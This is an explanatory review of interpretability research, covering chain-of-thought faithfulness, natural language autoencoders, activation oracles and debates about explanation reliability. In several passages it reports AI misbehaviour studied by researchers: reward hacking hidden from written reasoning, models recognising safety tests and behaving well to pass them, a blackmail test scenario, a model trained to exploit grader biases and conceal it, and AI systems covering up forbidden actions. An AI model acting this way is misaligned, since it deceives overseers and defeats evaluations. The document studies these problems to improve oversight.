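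These rates are low but may still be an improvement on earlier models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than models without this training. The paper suggests that rewarding models by fixed rules may encourage faithful reasoning.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. Averaged over hints, each model acknowledged the influence in between 39.7% and 89.9% of these cases. The number of parameters a model used for each token explained only 7% of the variation between models.

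DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the new criteria were looser. The criteria strongly affect the rate. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure searched the reasoning for keywords and used three other models to judge the cases where it found none. The table shows how often each procedure counted a hint as acknowledged. It omits the sixth hint, which reordered the options without adding text.

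| What the hint said | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

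The professor's opinion has the second-lowest acknowledgement rate by one procedure and the highest by the other. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, even if the model then presents its conclusion as independently reasoned. Whether such a chain of thought counts as faithful depends on whether faithfulness requires only mentioning the influence or also admitting that it was decisive. An acknowledgement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule used to calculate it.

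A model may also acknowledge some kinds of hints more often than others. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Someone who checked only for harmful hints would have thought the model's stated reasoning was far more complete than it was.

Users often see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. In a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The short justification given with an answer is thus much less informative than the reasoning that produced it.

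### Training that hides the evidence

Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can help people catch bad behaviour without being completely faithful, if it tends to reveal the behaviour that matters for safety. But training may weaken this connection. Chen and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. When training made models use hints as shortcuts more often, their written reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

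A more direct example comes from a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

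If shortcuts increased in proportion to the signs of them, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Anyone judging the training by the model's wording would have thought the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the change. This was a small run and not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

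Cheng also points out that some models already have considerable control over what they write in their reasoning. On CoTControl, a benchmark that measures this ability, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not yet exist.

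## Explanations of activations written by a language model

Claude's account of how it added two numbers did not match the steps that researchers had traced. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method meant to tie a model's words more closely to its activations. The researchers trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic now uses such descriptions to audit its models before release. The descriptions have helped researchers trace a fault to its source in the training data, but they also contain many invented details, and the describing model may be guessing from what it already knows.

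### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it uses text instead of a list of learned features. One part, the verbalizer, is a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt containing an instruction to describe a vector, with an activation from the residual stream in place of one of the prompt's tokens. It then writes a few short paragraphs. The other part, the reconstructor, is a copy of the same model cut off after the layer the activation came from. It takes only those paragraphs as input and outputs a vector.

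The loss is ‖h − R(z)‖², where h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction. If h is (0.6, 0.8), a description that leads to the reconstruction (1, 0) has a loss of 0.80, and one that leads to (0.8, 0.6) has a loss of 0.08. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is discrete text and gradients can't pass through it. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with lower losses more likely.

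Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the share of variation explained. They divide the average loss by the activations' average squared distance from their mean, then subtract the result from 1. If those averages are 0.15 and 0.5, the score is 0.7. Always outputting the mean would score 0.

Plain copies of the model produced nonsense at first because the verbalizer had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. So the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read many passages and guess what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, then trained both parts on these guesses. The score was 0.3 to 0.4 after this initial training, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

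### What good reconstruction leaves open

The loss does not compare the description with the passage the model was reading. If the verbalizer wrote "a recipe" for every passage about dogs and "dogs" for every recipe, and the reconstructor had learned the same swap, the reconstructions could be perfect even though every description was false. Šekrst and Geld (2026) also argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about it.

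An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* came close to this extreme. The researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For the warm start, they had Claude write sensible guesses for the first NLA and falsehoods for the second. After reinforcement learning, the first explained 70% of the variation and the second 68%, but 99.3% of the second's claims did not fit the passage. Even in the ordinary NLA, the share of claims that fitted fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

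Much of the reconstruction may depend on the last paragraph of each description, which concerns the final token. Claude usually quoted that token correctly even when it made false claims, and an NLA trained to write only that paragraph still scored 0.67. Training removes text that is useless for reconstruction. When the researchers ended every warm-start example with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. A false claim that varies with the activation can survive training because the reconstructor can learn what the claim stands for.

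In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much reconstruction depends on individual claims. The test took descriptions from a released NLA for the same Qwen model, replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative, and reran the reconstructor. Replacing the claim made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true figure is probably higher, because a control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

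Dingeto also trained NLAs on artificial data with known content. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false statements that the reconstructor relied on. A separately trained reconstructor made little use of the codes but still relied on the true statements, so swapping reconstructors can expose the codes.

Descriptions can also become unreadable during training. Without a warm start, some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The finished NLAs stayed readable, though their writing got worse during training. To look for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. These results are evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order. They are less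 informative about the kind of code Dingeto found, because translation preserves false claims.

### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests in which they knew what information an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, although the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86% on a text classification test. The tests are useful for comparing stages of training, but they do not show that anyone needs an NLA to get the answers, because a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all of them.

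The descriptions are more reliable about themes than about details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a passage's theme were true, compared with 28% about named people or things and 24% about other details. For one passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

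Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true, and deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but neither pattern reliably showed whether a claim in a single description was true. Researchers can check claims about a passage by reading it, but they cannot check claims about the model's internal reasoning that way, and those claims interest them most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend looking for themes that recur across descriptions.

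Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made descriptions substantially more accurate by having a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones during a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that longer training could improve reconstruction while making descriptions less informative about how a model had solved a maths problem. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the objective so that the reconstructor models the whole range of activations a description could fit, instead of a single one. This slowed the growth of invented claims.

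### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the reply and rarely mentioned other languages. The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data.

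In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this interpretation. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed the tool's result.

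The researchers also used edited descriptions to change the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and edited the rest to match. They ran the reconstructor on both versions and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made that word more likely.

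A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Editing the description to say that even numbers were penalised increased odd answers more effectively than adding a random direction did. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

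### Signs that the model suspected a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, and it could use the affair to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle. Its written reasoning did not mention a test, but the NLA's descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

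To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's responses and counted a conversation as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions indicated that the model thought it was being tested. This method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.

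These rates depend on the number of tokens sampled. If each description had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the procedure would wrongly flag about 5% of conversations when sampling 50 tokens from each and 18% when sampling 200. It can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer conversations than a check of the model's own words did, because the relevant remark was a small part of a long response. The researchers advise using the rates only for comparisons.

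Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed as expected. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations they tried. Adding to the model's activations a direction associated with being tested raised the measure, and subtracting that direction lowered it.

Both results fit the claim that the model suspected a test, but other explanations remain. The verbalizer is a copy of Opus 4.6 and might recognise an artificial scenario from what the activation reveals about the prompt, even if the model had not. More realistic prompts would also make the verbalizer less likely to do this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that it has less scope for such inferences because it sees only one activation at a time. The added direction came from comparing prompts that did and did not state that the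 model was being tested, so a verbalizer that only read the direction would also mention tests.

### An automated audit

In the most practical test, an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find out what was wrong with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers had trained this model on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the systems that score language models during training. They had then taught it to exploit most of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such biases.

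Agents that could talk to the model and use an NLA sometimes succeeded without any access to its training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of biased scoring. When agents could search all the training data, an NLA raised their success rate further. When they could search only the early training data, which contained the fictional documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. NLAs also did not help agents find significantly more of the individual habits.

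The researchers had not trained the NLA on the fictional documents, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, which had already learned about the study. This matters if the description is supposed to show what a particular activation contains, but not if an auditor only wants to know what the model has learned. The result also depended on the layer, since an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the idea behind them.

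An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to describe every token in a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation by averaging activations over several tokens. Averaging made it easier to detect facts a model had made up, which affect a whole stretch of text, but harder to find a secret word that shows up mainly at one token.

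### Activation oracles and the J-lens

An activation oracle answers a researcher's question about an activation instead of writing an open-ended description. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive or which words came next. They then tested the oracles on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. Oracles often answer wrongly without signalling doubt, and they can base a plausible answer on the wording of a leading question. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that when an oracle answers in its own words, agreement among 20 sampled answers best indicates how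 far to trust it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. The lens ranks tokens by how strongly an activation tends to make the model write them, now or later. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the residual stream would affect the last layer's stream at the same token and later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. The lens multiplies an activation by J and then scores every token in the vocabulary as the model does at its last layer. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the top tokens included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. The lens doesn't use a language model to write an explanation, which could be made up, but it misses concepts that take more than one token, and an average effect may not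 hold for a particular prompt.

Its developers claim that the few words active at any moment form something like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the human brain, a small store of information that many processes can use and that people can report. When they suppressed this part of the activations, which they call the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, describe several close parallels with the human workspace and their limits, and propose further tests. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* reports a more critical response from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who objected that the definition drops most requirements beyond the ability to report information. He also pointed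 out that an older method, the logit lens, which leaves out J, already finds much of the same structure. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, treats the comparison with the brain as separate from the claim that the model stores intermediate results in this form. It reports reproducing the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B.

### Reading the activation or guessing

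A verbalizer can produce a correct description without revealing anything about how the model processed its input. It may recover the prompt from the activation and answer from that, or it may rely on its own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested earlier verbalizers for both problems. One verbalizer used activations from Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions such as which currency a country uses, and was right 64% of the time. The same language model also scored 64% when given the prompt instead of the activations. A test that a model can pass this easily from text alone provides little evidence about what a verbalizer reads from the activations.

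Li and colleagues tested whether the verbalizer was answering from its own knowledge by inventing people and training the target model on their biographies. They then gave the target model a prompt about each person and asked the verbalizer about that person's country and other attributes. The table shows how often the verbalizer named the right country.

| What the target model had learned | Text only | Verbalizer with activations |
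|---|---|---|
| Countries that suited the people's names | 36% | 72% |
| The same attributes, shuffled among the people | 2% | 3% |
| Made-up people with made-up countries | 0% | 0% |

The verbalizer did well only when the name itself was a clue. In another experiment with made-up people, its accuracy averaged 24% over six attributes when both models had learned the facts, and 27% when only the verbalizer had. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so chance accounts for some of this accuracy, but whether the target model had learned the facts seems to have made little difference.

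Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled facts, using activation oracles that had never learned them. The oracles for open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly 35% of the time. This control answers the objection most directly. Neither the prompt nor the oracle contained the answers, so the oracles must have read some of them from the activations, though they did not do so reliably.

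The best evidence that NLA descriptions do more than repeat the input text comes from Bazzani and Mossing. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Repeating the text should not have given it this advantage. But the warm-start descriptions came from the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the verbalizer could have learned from them to draw inferences that Qwen does not make itself. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) raises the related difficulty that a verbalizer that starts from the same base model as its target shares the target's assumptions, and current work does not separate the verbalizer's assumptions from the target's.

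Some words appear in explanations regardless of what the activation contains. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers generated descriptions of models trained to keep secret words, and checked how often each word appeared in descriptions of models with a different secret. For one Qwen model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions where it was not the secret, so its appearance where it was the secret was weak evidence that the method had detected it.

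Even an accurate description may not explain why a model behaved as it did. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt concluded that open NLAs can possibly reveal the steps a model takes to solve a maths problem without writing them out, but not reliably. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used a harder test, which was to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Predictors that could use NLAs or other activation tools did no better than one that saw only the conversation. The NLA outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it affected, but they explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases.

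## What the cases share and where they differ

The nine cases concern different questions about a network and rely on different kinds of evidence. In most, other researchers ran the hardest test after the explanation had become well known.

| Case | Question | Evidence | Hardest test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image heat maps | Which pixels mattered? | Slopes of the class score | Scrambling the weights | Some maps changed, but guided backpropagation barely did |
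| Feature scores | How much did each feature contribute? | Outputs with features present or missing | A theorem about predicting the effect of a change | Can be no better than guessing |
| Information bottleneck | Why do trained networks generalise? | Binned activations during training | Other activation functions and exact measurements | No general compression phase |
| Information in language models | What does a layer keep, and does the model use it? | Entropy estimates and probes | Removing or editing the information | Models use some of what probes find |
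| Modular addition | What algorithm does the network run? | Weights, activations and ablations | Rival explanations and proofs | Frequencies confirmed, other steps disputed |
| Recall of facts | Where does the model recall a fact? | Restored activations | Editing each fact at several layers | Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit |
| Sparse autoencoders | Which concepts do activations contain? | Sparse reconstruction and labelled examples | Random weights and different seeds | Similar label scores on random models, unstable features |
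| Claude's addition | What steps led to one answer? | An attribution graph | Suppressing features in the original model | Two paths supported, much left untraced |
| Natural language autoencoders | What does an activation mean in words? | Reconstruction from a description | Starting from false descriptions | False claims reconstructed almost as well |

Explanations held up best where researchers changed the network and correctly predicted the result, as they did with the Othello board. But such changes also misled people about where a model stores a fact.

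### Film reviews and a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of these problems arise because the evidence fails to single out one explanation. Its first example is a simpler failure. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and looked for activation patterns that correlated with whether a review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual test of statistical significance, which allows a 5% chance of a false alarm. At that rate, 600 meaningless patterns would produce about 30 false alarms. Standard corrections for testing many patterns at once would probably remove them.

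A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of the reviews better than chance from a random network's activations. This result is real, so no correction removes it. Positive and negative reviews contain different words, and some of that difference remains in the activations. This doesn't show that the network computed the sentiment.

The paper recommends comparing a trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. Researchers run the same method on B random copies and count how many, K, do at least as well as the trained network. The p-value, which estimates how often a result this good would occur if training had made no difference, is (K + 1)/(B + 1). With only 20 random copies, it can be as low as 1/21, or about 0.048, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

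The researchers tried this with 100 random copies. Every layer of trained BERT beat guessing on sentiment, but none was significantly better than the random copies. On parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the copies. The researchers also used Pythia-160M, a small language model, to predict the location of places from their names. The model's starting vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers did clearly better by the end of the network. Comparing a trained model with random copies therefore shows how much the trained layers add to a probe's success.

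### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four faults:

- Estimation error: the result depends on chance, such as the random seed or the choice of inputs.
- Poor fit: even the best explanation of the permitted kind does not match the network well.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch: researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another.

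In four of the nine cases, the main fault is a mismatch between what the method measures and what people take it to show. Guided backpropagation largely redraws the image, but viewers think its map explains why the network chose one class over another. A SHAP score compares an output with an average, but people read it as the effect of a small change in the input. The information bottleneck plots were meant to show mutual information but showed clustering. Probes detect what information a layer contains, but researchers often report that the model uses it.

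In four other cases, the main problem is non-identifiability. Rival algorithms for modular addition fit much of the same evidence. Causal tracing measures a real effect, but it cannot show that a fact is stored in one place, because several layers may be able to supply the answer. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds divide the same activations into different features. A natural language autoencoder can produce good reconstructions from both true and false descriptions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that its training does not explicitly reward faithful ones.

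The main problem with the attribution graphs for Claude is poor fit, because they need error terms to account for what the features miss. Claude's own account of how it adds is a case of mismatch, because it is better evidence of how people explain addition than of how Claude does it.

Most of the cases involve some estimation error, but it is not the main fault in any of them, so larger samples and more random seeds would not have been enough to fix them. The categories also overlap. For example, researchers have altered images so that a network's output stays the same while the heat map explaining that output changes arbitrarily. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as non-identifiability, because two very different maps fit the same behaviour.

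### Too little evidence and several sufficient causes

One reason an explanation can be non-identifiable is that the evidence is too limited. For example, two models can give a feature the same SHAP score but respond in opposite ways to a small change in that feature. The main remedy is to restrict the explanations or models under consideration. If the model is known to be linear, for instance, the score does determine the effect of a change. Researchers use simple probes for a similar reason.

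In other cases, the network really does contain several causes, each enough to produce the behaviour. Suppose it copies a binary input X to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Researchers test a proposed circuit by setting everything outside it to 0.

| Units in the circuit | Output when X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (the whole network) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
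| A only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, the first three circuits all behave like the network. Choosing the smallest does not single one out, because A and B are interchangeable. Forcing each unit to 1 rules out every circuit except the complete one. Intervening in more ways therefore solves the problem here, but this is difficult in a large network, because a backup pathway may operate only on certain inputs and researchers do not know in advance which interventions will reveal it.

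### Counting the explanations of tiny networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied networks small enough to list the possible explanations. Their main example computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three units. They looked for explanations made of logic gates, such as AND and OR, and checked these explanations with two standard approaches.

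The first approach is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues tested every circuit in the network and kept those that computed exclusive-or perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each unit as a logic gate by treating its lower activations as 0 and its higher ones as 1. An interpretation had to be consistent from one layer to the next.

For example, in the counting network from the first section, unit p has activations 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). It is an OR gate if only 0 counts as low, and an AND gate if both 0 and 1 do. The other unit, q, can only be AND. If p is OR, the output is "p and not q", which is exclusive-or. If p is AND, both units are low for (0, 0) and (1, 0), but the network's outputs for these inputs differ, so this interpretation fails.

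Only one interpretation of the whole counting network remains. In the network that Méloux and colleagues trained, 85 circuits worked perfectly and had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

The second approach starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms that compute exclusive-or with logic gates and searched for units that could represent each gate. To test a match, they replaced those units' activations with the ones produced by a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. The share of correct predictions is called interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159 matches with perfect accuracy, some for each algorithm.

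Some of these explanations describe the same algorithm, because the researchers counted an algorithm found in two places as two incompatible explanations. But the totals are also incomplete, because the circuit search did not cover gates spread over several units.

The researchers repeated the experiment with other gates and network sizes. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm approach. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations, as expected if the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits.

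Large language models learn far more tasks, which might leave less room for rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not hold for these models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation will solve it, because one extra unit is a poor reason to reject an explanation that describes a completely different algorithm. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or to pass several different kinds of test.

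Researchers may also not need a single explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. But if two explanations of a network make the same predictions for ordinary inputs and different predictions about the effect of an edit, anyone planning that edit needs to know which is right.

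### Matching almost any network to any algorithm

Under causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, a network implements an algorithm if its activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing the activations and changing the corresponding variables have matching effects. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm for the same task.

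The main assumptions are that the network and the algorithm give the same answers, that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that some setting of each layer's activations produces each possible output.

A slightly altered counting network illustrates the result. If the weight on x₁ is 1.001 instead of 1, the hidden layer distinguishes all four inputs. Suppose someone claims that this network compares its inputs instead of counting them. In the claimed algorithm, A is 1 if x₁ is greater than x₂, B is 1 if x₂ is greater than x₁, and the output is A OR B. This mapping appears to support the claim:

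| A | B | Hidden activations (p, q) | Network's output, p − 2q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) or (2.001, 1.001) | 0 or −0.001 |
| 1 | 0 | (1.001, 0.001) | 0.999 |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (3, 1) | 1 |

No input produces the activations (3, 1), but the mapping must include them because an intervention can set A and B to 1 together. After rounding, the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts for every combination of A and B. However, the network still counts, and the comparison happens in the mapping, which identifies each input and looks up the right values of A and B.

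A linear mapping could not do this, because the point (1.001, 0.001) lies on the line between (1, 0) and (2.001, 1.001), and no linear rule can separate it from both. Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear mappings that reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on networks with random weights.

One reply is to allow only linear mappings, as most research on causal abstraction does. This restriction assumes that networks store information as directions in their activations, and a linear search will miss anything they store differently. If researchers allow nonlinear mappings, they need a principled limit on complexity, which nobody has. A failed search also does not show that the information is missing, since linear probes found the Othello board only after researchers changed the labels.

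The theorem shows only that suitable complicated mappings exist, so it does not invalidate results from simple ones. It is also compatible with the view that a network really runs one particular algorithm, but anyone who holds that view still needs evidence showing which algorithm it is.

### Interpretable models instead of explanations

One response to these difficulties, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), is to stop relying on explanations of opaque models for important decisions. An explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs, since otherwise it could replace the model. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the person affected may not know whether it is wrong in their case.

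Rudin also argued that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful features. On criminal records from Florida, a few rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts.

The argument for using readable models is strongest for tables of data, where people often use SHAP. It is weaker for language models, because a short list of rules that predicts rearrest does not show that a readable model could write software. A readable model can also learn a misleading rule, such as that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

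### Studying training

Biderman and colleagues recommend studying how training produces a behaviour instead of trying to correct it afterwards. They give the example of DALL-E 2, an image generator that mostly produced pictures of white men when asked for a CEO. OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but left the model's bias in place.

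Biderman and colleagues propose judging progress by whether researchers can predict a model's properties before training ends, change the course of training when it is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. Developers can already predict a model's final loss from its size and computing budget. Partly trained copies of a model predict what text it will memorise better than smaller, fully trained models do. Biderman and colleagues warn that successful prediction is not enough, because someone can fit a curve to past results without understanding them.

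Research on training can have the same faults as research on finished networks, as the information bottleneck theory did. It can also depend on that research. For example, Nanda and colleagues could follow the modular addition circuit through training only after finding it in the finished network.

### Judging methods by set tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were disappointed with the progress of this work, including their own. Most existing methods also struggled with large models, long chains of thought and models acting as agents.

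The team now starts from a problem that matters for AI safety and chooses a measurable proxy task that shows whether a method helps. Examples include finding a goal that researchers have hidden in a model and predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. The team tries simple methods first, such as prompting or probing, and develops new ones only if those fail.

The team's 2024 work on sparse autoencoders helped persuade it of the value of practical tests. Researchers had measured progress by how well an autoencoder reconstructed activations with a given number of active features, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable. They learned more by testing the features on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful prompts.

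Their main example of useful interpretability is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, but it had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

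The researchers could show that the 0% result was misleading without fully explaining how Claude recognises a test. They only needed a direction that sufficiently reduced its awareness of being tested. Steering can also disturb a model in other ways, so the steering result is more convincing if changes of the same size in random directions have less effect.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3), Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had historically focused on understanding models completely. Over the past year it had moved towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new research on how models think at different levels of abstraction.

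One reason is that models may be doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and its written output may not show this.

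### Objections and the case for full mechanisms

In the discussion after DeepMind's announcement, one critic argued that choosing research by its expected impact steers people away from important science. The critic said Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to have an impact within ten years. Another participant replied that most progress comes from gradual improvements, which can substantially reduce the risks from AI without a complete theory of intelligence. Nanda and colleagues do not rule out that more ambitious work could succeed with enough time.

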